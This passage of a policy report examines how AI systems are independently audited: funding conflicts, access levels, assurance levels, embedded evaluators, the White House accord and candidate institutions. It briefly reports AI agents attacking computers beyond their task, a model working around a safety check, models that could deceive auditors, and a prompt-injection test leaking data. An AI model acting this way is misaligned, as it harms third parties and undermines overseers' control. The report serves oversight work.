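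Frontier AI also has only a few developers and not many people qualified to examine them. Choosing at random from three evaluators offers less protection than choosing from dozens, especially if one of the three knows far more about the risk being assessed. Gujarat's regulator could also order a polluting plant to close, so plants had a reason to respond to honest readings. An honest report on an AI developer will have less effect if no one has the power to act on it.

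Evaluators have tried other ways to reduce their dependence on developers. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* bars funding that would give a funder editorial control and requires Transluce to disclose which evaluations were paid for. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. But in 2025, unconditional donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up another 6%. These donations don't pay for a particular result, but an organisation that gets more than a third of its income from employees of the companies it studies could still worry about offending them. Transluce's disclosure allows readers to take this into account.

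More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. Under its conditions, an AI company could not make an evaluator's payment depend on the findings, own or control the evaluator, or do any other significant business with it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a large partnership with Anthropic to help clients adopt Claude. The firm may do excellent evaluations, but it is hard to see how it meets the condition on other business. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent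 evaluation.

The case against letting developers choose their auditors is strong on the bad incentives this creates, but weaker on what should replace it. Developers could pay a levy that someone else distributes, so that they fund audits without choosing the auditors. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, whereas banning developer funding might leave auditors with too little money to do the job.

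### What an auditor can examine

An honest, independent auditor can still reach wrong conclusions if they have very little access. Suppose the vendor's hiring program gives low scores to applicants with foreign diplomas. An auditor could discover the pattern by sending queries. An auditor with access to the model's internals could trace it to the part that processes university names. The vendor's documents might show that the training data contained hardly any foreign graduates, and an engineer might mention having warned a manager about this a year earlier.

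Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so auditors learn little about cases they didn't think to test. They usually can't test the parts of a system separately, and may not know whether an answer is harmless because the model is safe or because a filter blocked a dangerous answer. Queries also give them little help in finding the cause of a fault or how to fix it.

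White-box access allows more powerful methods. An auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause a failure, which is much quicker than guessing. The auditor can also look for signs of a hidden ability in the model's internal activity, or train a copy a little further to see whether behaviour that the developer had suppressed returns. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

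Queries are still enough for some purposes. *Gender Shades* relied on them to expose serious errors. The case for deeper access is strongest when an auditor wants to reassure people, because even a thousand good outputs can't prove that a system never does something, though a single bad one can disprove it. But deeper access doesn't guarantee that an audit will succeed, since methods for interpreting a model's internals are still unreliable.

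Developers object that more access makes it easier for someone to steal a model or leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors can work through a restricted connection that does not expose the model's parameters, or at a secure site, with legal penalties for leaks. Financial auditors and outside security testers already see sensitive information on similar terms.

Too many documents can also overwhelm an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, who can point to the few documents that matter. He also wants an audit team to have a counterpart for each role on the development team, which would worsen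 the shortage of qualified auditors.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, which indicate how much the auditor had to take on trust. The levels depend on what an auditor can conclude, so a company could do badly in an audit at a high level or well in one at a low level.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
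|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | A particular system has certain properties, if that information is right | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with some assumptions left untested | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
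| AAL-3 | Evidence on the full range of systems and processes, with few assumptions left | Much the same as AAL-2, but with less risk that a false statement by the company has misled the auditor | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Lawfare describes the top of this scale as "treaty-grade" verification, which rival governments could rely on without trusting each other's companies. It also mentions the "Volkswagen problem", which refers to Volkswagen diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Inspectors measured the exhaust correctly but reached the wrong conclusion because the cars polluted more on the road.

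Brundage and colleagues judge that the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. To rule out deception, as AAL-4 requires, an auditor would have to confirm that the model being audited is the one customers use, that nobody has edited the records, and that the company isn't training another model on computers it has not disclosed. Interviews can't establish any of this if the staff are lying or don't know. Auditors would need a reliable technical way to check what a data centre is running without exposing the company's secrets. They call for research on such methods and for trials of AAL-3, and later of AAL-4.

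A high level of assurance also goes out of date, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met. An annual audit of the kind Illinois requires can't provide that on its own.

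### Putting evaluators inside the company

One way to give evaluators deeper and more continuous access is to embed them in AI companies. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to doing so whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

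The proposal for embedded evaluators followed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation company Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the developer's procedures as on the model. Apollo has a stake in the idea because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing still holds.

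Krywko reports that, under Amodei's terms, evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Anthropic has put part of this into practice. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, which studies biological risks. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. By contrast, when Jurkovic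 and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's claims about misalignment for METR, under terms agreed earlier, the company could have blocked the whole review.

Other developers have made looser commitments. In late September, several of them joined Anthropic in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter definitions, but the same lack of definitions let New York's auditors vary so widely. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators be one of five elements of future legislation.

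### What readers saw of the first deep assessment

On 5 November, METR published its first results from this deeper access. They are an imperfect test of the embedded arrangement, because METR's access for this work began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the arrangement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a business consultant's blog post (Brinsa, 2026), reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected.

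Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI helping to build the models, with substantial uncertainty.

METR's access revealed information that the public could not otherwise have learned. Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that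 the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Neither version of the report was false, but the public one was more reassuring than the private one justified.

However, readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public benchmark analysis gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how task difficulty is assumed to vary. That range is too wide to support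 "about twice" without the redacted evidence.

Anthropic did not redact Jurkovic and colleagues' review, which drew only on the company's own report. The later assessment drew on internal records and interviews. Deeper access lets evaluators learn more, but it also exposes more information that the company may want to withhold, so a report can contain less evidence even when evaluators have a stronger right to publish.

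### Objections and replies

Chiodo thinks that reserving a right to redact in the first proposal means the game is already lost "in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, not technical. Amodei's promise not to suppress unfavourable findings only partly answers these concerns. Anthropic let METR publish the awkward conclusion about the early-warning threshold, but a company can keep such a promise and still remove the evidence that would make a conclusion like that persuasive. Outsiders can't tell whether it had a good reason for the removal.

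Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, company co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern has some basis, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason and make the same redactions, so readers can't tell from the redactions which motive Anthropic had.

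In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues for a higher standard in which evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. Publishing evidence also lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators, since they cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one by the verdict alone. The November assessment falls well short of this standard, and METR itself regretted how much readers had to rely on its judgement.

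Cotra also doubts that evaluators should concentrate on verifying companies' claims, because most claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by contrast, describes evaluations built around confirming or refuting developers' safety claims. The two approaches can work together if evaluators first push a developer to make a claim precise. For instance, "our monitoring is effective" could become "our monitors catch 95% of planted attempts at sabotage". Where nobody can yet state a precise claim, Cotra's approach of gathering evidence on an open question is more useful.

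Another objection is that evaluators who share an office with the people they examine may lose their independence. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo describes auditors who go to Friday drinks with the staff and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. The banking precedent supports both this objection and Amodei's proposal. In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published secret recordings by a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs, which they supervised. Bank supervisors also have legal powers as public officials, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

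Chiodo's two demands conflict, because auditors who spend more time talking to staff are more likely to befriend them. Companies and evaluators can reduce this risk without reducing access. An evaluator could assign its staff to a different company every year or two, or have colleagues who never visit the office review the draft. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want each company to have several evaluators and to let them disclose their disagreements, which would make it easier to notice if one had become too lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers in either direction, since the prospect of a job at Anthropic could influence an evaluator more than socializing with its staff.

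In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (*Just Security*, 2026), Aswad asks whether Anthropic's approach will create any meaningful oversight. So far, the arrangement has given outsiders better information, but METR can't make Anthropic delay a model, and Anthropic decides what METR may show the public. Apollo similarly warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

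The dispute over redactions would be easier to resolve if Anthropic did not make the final decision on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should receive full, unredacted reports in some cases. A regulator who had read one could also rule on each redaction, much as a judge reads a disputed document in private before deciding whether to release it. Someone with no stake in Anthropic's lead over its competitors would then have confirmed that the redacted passages contained trade secrets, without revealing them to the public.

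## Institutions that could do the work

Six of the largest AI companies have promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. They can choose almost anyone, because the agreement they signed sets no qualifications for the job.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the two-page accord sets out for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

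1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

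The third layer is an audit of the organisation. An auditor can confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without establishing that its models are safe. For example, the monitoring might catch 95% of a model's attempts to break into other computers, as the company intended, and the other 5% could still be intolerable. Most of the safety validation stays in the first layer, with the company.

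No one can enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and opposes federal legislation, and that Congress was at an impasse. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. The task force had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.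 There is no date by which the auditors must finish. The promise of a board review is weaker still. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January. (Both reports list SpaceX where the September ones had xAI.)

The order of these deadlines is odd, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors would apply. The companies also write those standards, so a company could pick its auditor first and then adopt a standard knowing that the auditor will find compliance easy to confirm. A good auditor could use the same month to push for a stricter standard, although it would be arguing with a new client.

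Some companies have already chosen outside assessors. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internals of models. OpenAI says this fulfils its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that may be true and calls the partners credible, but argues that the agreements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic is in early talks with several organisations besides METR, SecureBio and Accenture, including Hugging Face, whose computers OpenAI's agents attacked in the summer.

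### Five tests for an assessor

Five properties matter in an assessor. Authority is the power to demand evidence, and expertise is the skill to understand it. Independence means having little to gain or lose from the result, and for a public body this includes independence from the government's own interests. Capacity means having enough people and money for the number of systems to be assessed. Accountability means that someone can correct or replace an assessor who does bad work.

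| Institution | Authority | Expertise | Independence | Capacity | Accountable to | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal teams | Whatever managers allow | Know the system best | Very low | High | Managers, the board | Safety validation, drafting impact assessments |
| Accounting and certification firms | By contract | Strong on records and controls | Limited, as the client pays | High | Professional bodies, courts | Compliance audits |
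| Non-profit evaluators | By agreement | Strong on frontier models | Fairly high, with close social ties | Low | Donors, public opinion | Safety validation of frontier models |
| State AI institutes | Mostly by agreement | Strong, with access to secret intelligence | High from companies, low from ministers | Moderate | Ministers, legislatures | Safety validation for weapons and cyberattacks |
| Regulators | Legal powers | Uneven | High | Low for the number of companies | Courts, legislatures | Compliance audits |
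| Notified bodies | Can refuse a certificate | Strong on product safety | Limited, as the manufacturer pays | Moderate | National authorities | Conformity assessment |
| Public audit offices | Legal powers over government | Strong on administration | Very high | Low | Parliaments | Audits of government systems |
| Universities | Little | Strong on methods | Usually high | Low and slow | Other researchers | Bias audits, impact evaluations |
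| Journalists | Public records laws | Strong on investigation | High | Very low | Readers, courts | Outside audits |

No institution does well on all five tests. Those with legal powers tend to have too few specialists, while those with the most specialists usually need a company's permission to examine its systems.

### Internal teams

A company's own staff can test a model during training, when faults are easiest to fix. They also see how people use it afterwards. Anthropic's staff, for example, measured how often Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety check during internal use, which an outsider could not have done without the same records.

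Their weakness is a lack of authority. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. Executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. The accord's fourth layer is a sensible response because it gives worried staff a route to directors who do not run the product. It will help only if those directors hear about a problem before the launch and can delay the launch.

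Internal teams are also well placed to write an impact assessment, since they can change the design in response. But customers can't get much assurance from an assessment that the company's own employees wrote.

### Accounting and certification firms

Accountants already examine technology companies. In a SOC 2 examination, a certified public accountant checks a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy against criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. In the more demanding version, the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, not just whether they existed on one day.

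In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that wrote the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents. The partners describe the offering as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to Desai, it combines a SOC 2 examination of the company with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Quarterly tests improve on a yearly audit because a company may change its model several times a year.

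CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* describes an example of the technical half. Schellman, which Desai runs, certified the AI agents of Fieldguide, a company that sells software to accounting firms. AIUC-1 covers data protection, limits on what an agent may do, resistance to attack and error prevention.

Suppose the supermarket chain replaced its hiring program with an agent that also answers applicants' emails. A test of this kind could show that hidden text in one application makes the agent reveal another person's address, but not whether the chain should let an agent reject people or what happens to those it rejects.

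AIUC also sells insurance against the failures of AI agents. This gives it a better incentive than most certifiers have, because it may have to pay for the damage if it certifies and insures a dangerous agent. However, the incentive applies only to harms that lead to claims. An applicant who never learns why an agent rejected her will not make a claim, so an insurer could profitably certify an agent that discriminates in ways nobody can see.

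Certification firms have the staff and habits to do large numbers of routine audits. Their professional bodies can discipline them, and clients can sue them. Expertise in models is harder for them to supply. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. The standards are also still changing. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026), the AICPA is taking comments on new SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027. That is two weeks after the accord's deadline for hiring auditors.

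Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations measure only performance. They leave out, for example, how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request.

### Non-profit evaluators

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce employ people who are qualified to work for a frontier developer, including some who have done so. These organizations are the strongest candidates for finding dangerous abilities or signs of deception, because accountants would not know what to look for.

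These institutions are also small. A small team at METR took 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees to assess how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic released a new version of its main model within about the same 11 weeks. The same team would need 66 weeks to study that one question at all six signatories of the accord.

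An evaluator that works at several companies can at least compare them. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other developers. METR might be able to explain the difference with data from inside two or three companies, and it now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

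Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. METR took part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. METR takes no funding from frontier developers, and its spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. People in the field reply that it has always been small, and that former employees of the developers are well qualified to evaluate models.

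None of this shows that METR got anything wrong, but AI evaluation lacks the clear rule that financial auditing has for such cases. Someone who audits an American public company cannot have a spouse on its board. That rule would have allowed the finished investigation, because Christiano had not yet joined, but it would bar the same person from starting a new investigation of OpenAI. Evaluators could adopt it now and lose very little expertise.

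Non-profit evaluators are weakest on accountability. If one does careless work, donors may leave and journalists may write about it, but it needs no licence that an authority could revoke.

### State AI institutes

Governments have knowledge and equipment that private evaluators lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in defending against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and argues that no private company can replicate them. To judge whether a model's plan for a weapon would work, an evaluator may need facts that a government has kept secret for decades.

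The UK's AI Security Institute has produced the most substantial public record, including tests of how long experts need to break a model's safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards, or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

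Both institutes rely on the companies' consent, although the government behind an institute may have other powers. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned. A developer that knows this can happen has a strong reason to cooperate with a nominally voluntary test.

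The same episode raises a problem of accountability. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others to review a framework for evaluating models, but would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Some test questions have to stay secret, because publishing them would help someone build a weapon or let developers train models to pass. Those reasons don't apply to the criteria, and without seeing them the public can't tell whether the government set a demanding standard, or whether it treated a company it disliked more harshly than the others.

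Ministers' interests can also affect what an institute examines. In 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This result may well be right. But CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American industry, so when it reports findings about foreign rivals, it needs to publish methods that others can repeat.

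Money is a further constraint. IFP, an American think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, a public body that would examine every frontier developer. That minimum is less than half of what Anthropic expects to invest in its evaluation partnership with Accenture, which is at least $200 million a year on average.

A staff shortage would matter more if testing became compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises a proposed federal framework centred on a mandatory CAISI evaluation before each release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI were underfunded, the evaluation would only delay releases. The proposal also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several of its duties depend on the term.

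State institutes are well suited to safety validation for threats to national security. They are a poor choice for judging a hiring program because they lack expertise in discrimination and job losses, which are also mostly outside their remit.

### Regulators

A regulator can demand records from an unwilling company and, unlike any private auditor, can punish the company for what the records show.

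The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported in November 2024 on its audits of companies that supply AI hiring tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. A researcher submitting matched applications might have detected unequal scores, but could hardly have discovered that a vendor was storing guesses about applicants' ethnicity. However, the companies had agreed to these audits, so the worst vendors may not have taken part.

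The European Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville in 2023 to build its own technical expertise. The centre's data scientists help enforce the Digital Services Act, which allows the Commission to inspect a very large platform's premises and order the company to explain its algorithms and give access to its databases. This combination of legal power and in-house expertise is rare, but it covers only a few dozen services.

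New York City's experience shows the risk of giving a regulator a new duty without specialists to carry it out. The city's consumer department had legal authority over hiring tools but missed most of the problems that the State Comptroller's staff found in published bias audits. Such oversight can shield companies from scrutiny, since they can point to an official who looked and found nothing.

### Notified bodies and conformity assessment

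In European law, conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements. For riskier products, an outside organisation called a notified body must take part before the product can be sold. Notified bodies are often private companies, and a national authority approves each one to examine products of a certain type. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

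Under the EU AI Act, notified bodies will examine only a small part of high-risk AI. A company that builds a high-risk system for hiring, education, credit or public benefits carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. The vendor of the supermarket chain's hiring program would therefore assess it without a notified body, even once the Act's postponed duties apply.

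Notified bodies assess two main kinds of AI system. The first is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when the developer has not fully applied official European standards or no such standards exist. The second is AI in products that already need an outside check under other laws, such as many medical devices. For a biometric system, the notified body reviews the developer's quality management and documents, and can demand the training data. If that is not enough, it can also ask for the trained model. It then issues or refuses a certificate, and can later withdraw one it has issued.

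Medicine already provides examples. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for ChestLink, software that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. European law puts it in a risk class that requires assessment by a notified body. The task suits this kind of assessment because doctors can define the failure (a missed abnormality) and count how often it happens in a large set of X-rays.

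The best-known failure also comes from medicine. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system and visited eight times in about ten years, always with notice. It had checked the system described in the documents, which the factory did not follow. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that, under the rules of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the company's business records unless there were signs that something was wrong. The EU has since required surprise visits to makers of medical devices. An AI developer could deceive a notified body more easily than an implant factory could, by submitting one version of a model and selling another, so the body would need a way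 to confirm that the two are the same.

### Public audit offices

Most countries have an audit office that examines how the government spends money and reports to parliament. Ministers cannot choose it, dismiss it for an awkward report or refuse to give it documents. Such an office is therefore close to an ideal independent auditor for AI that governments use.

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government. It judged each one against basic requirements covering governance, the data and model, privacy and computer security. Three met all the requirements. The other six fell short, exposing the government to risks such as bias, data leaks and poor control over how the algorithm performed. One of the six was a police system that predicts where and when crimes are likely, and the police had not checked it for bias.

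In 2024 the same office published a broader survey, which counted 433 AI systems that 70 government organisations were using or had tried. Only 5% of them were in the government's public register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. At nine systems per investigation, the office would need 49 investigations to examine them all. It therefore has to sample, and a random sample would represent the whole government better than a selection of well-known cases.

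Audit offices can also ask whether a system achieved its purpose, which is close to an impact evaluation. But they usually can't order a ministry to stop using an algorithm, and they can't audit a private company's hiring program unless a public body buys it.

### Universities and journalists

Academics and reporters pick their own targets, and the company they examine can't replace them with someone friendlier. The students who searched employers' websites in New York and the reporters who obtained COMPAS scores did work that no official had ordered. In Amsterdam, reporters showed that outsiders can examine a model closely when a city cooperates.

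Universities are best suited to impact evaluations, which need control groups, patience and people who understand causal inference, but a three-year study can't help decide whether to release a model next month. Journalists work faster and reach more people, but they investigate one system at a time and have no duty to check it again a year later. Both are good at discovering problems that the official checks missed, but neither can provide the regular coverage that a law would require.

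### Registering, licensing and inspecting auditors

If companies choose among private assessors, someone has to check those assessors. Two California bills introduced in 2025 offer ways to start, one light and one heavier.

AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency before they carry out audits that state law requires. The public could look up auditors and report misconduct, and the agency could use those reports to decide which auditors to investigate first. Enrolment would not show that an auditor is competent, but a register would have helped in New York, where researchers had to search for audits one website at a time.

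Under the original version of SB 813, the state attorney general would have approved private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI developers that met them. Certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The idea resembles "regulatory markets", a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government decides what level of risk is acceptable and licenses private regulators. Each company must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's target.

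Competition could produce better methods, since a certifier with a quick and accurate test would win clients. It could also reward leniency, as it does among auditors, unless the government can measure whether each certifier's clients are safe. That is feasible for car crashes, but for catastrophes that may happen once or never, a lax certifier and a strict one would have the same clean record for years. Legal protection raises the stakes, because a certifier's mistake could cause a person injured by a certified product to lose a lawsuit.

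The most developed model for overseeing auditors comes from accounting. American accountants mostly reviewed one another until 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after Enron's collapse. A firm that audits public companies must register with the board and follow its standards. The board's inspectors visit the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and examine the evidence behind some of their audits. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Fees on public companies and brokers fund the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, supervises it.

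Its inspections suggest that auditors need oversight even in a mature profession. In 46% of the audits that inspectors reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The auditors' reports did not reveal these gaps. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and an opinion with too little evidence behind it may still be correct.

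Inioluwa Deborah Raji and other researchers proposed an oversight board for AI auditors in 2022, drawing on this model. Oversight of bias audits could work much as it does for financial accounts. Inspectors would take an auditor's data, recalculate the ratios and ask why figures were missing. To repeat some of the tests on a frontier model, they would need a preserved copy of the version the evaluator tested, along with its instructions and tools.

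A similar board for AI evaluators would face two serious difficulties. First, the accounting board enforces standards that the profession spent decades developing, whereas AI evaluators do not yet agree on what a good evaluation is. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A board that fixed the rules now might force everyone to use tests that will soon be outdated as models improve. Second, hundreds of firms audit public companies, but only a handful can evaluate a frontier model, and the board would compete with that handful for the same few specialists.

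A new board could start with rules that do not depend on the science. It could require auditors to disclose their clients and financial ties, keep their evidence, state what they did not examine, and report when a client has dismissed them. These rules would work for both a bias audit in New York and, from 2028, a frontier developer's audit in Illinois.

### Private auditors, public inspectors or a mixture

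People who favour private auditors argue that they can hire specialists within weeks, at salaries no civil servant earns, and start work without waiting for Congress. The White House prefers this approach. One official told Curi that the companies understand AI best and have "every right, reason and ability" to restrain their own models if they think the situation is so dire. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Competitors would have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them and would learn their rivals' secrets.

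The private approach is weak because a company can stop cooperating. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' work is good but "only based on their goodwill". A developer will be least willing to cooperate when it fears it is losing to a competitor, which is also when an inspection matters most.

Public inspectors would not depend on the consent of the companies they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors full time at nuclear power plants, recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry, and limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant. This arrangement addresses several objections to embedded evaluators, because the plant's owner helps pay for the inspection but doesn't choose the inspector, and the inspector moves on before forming close friendships with the staff.

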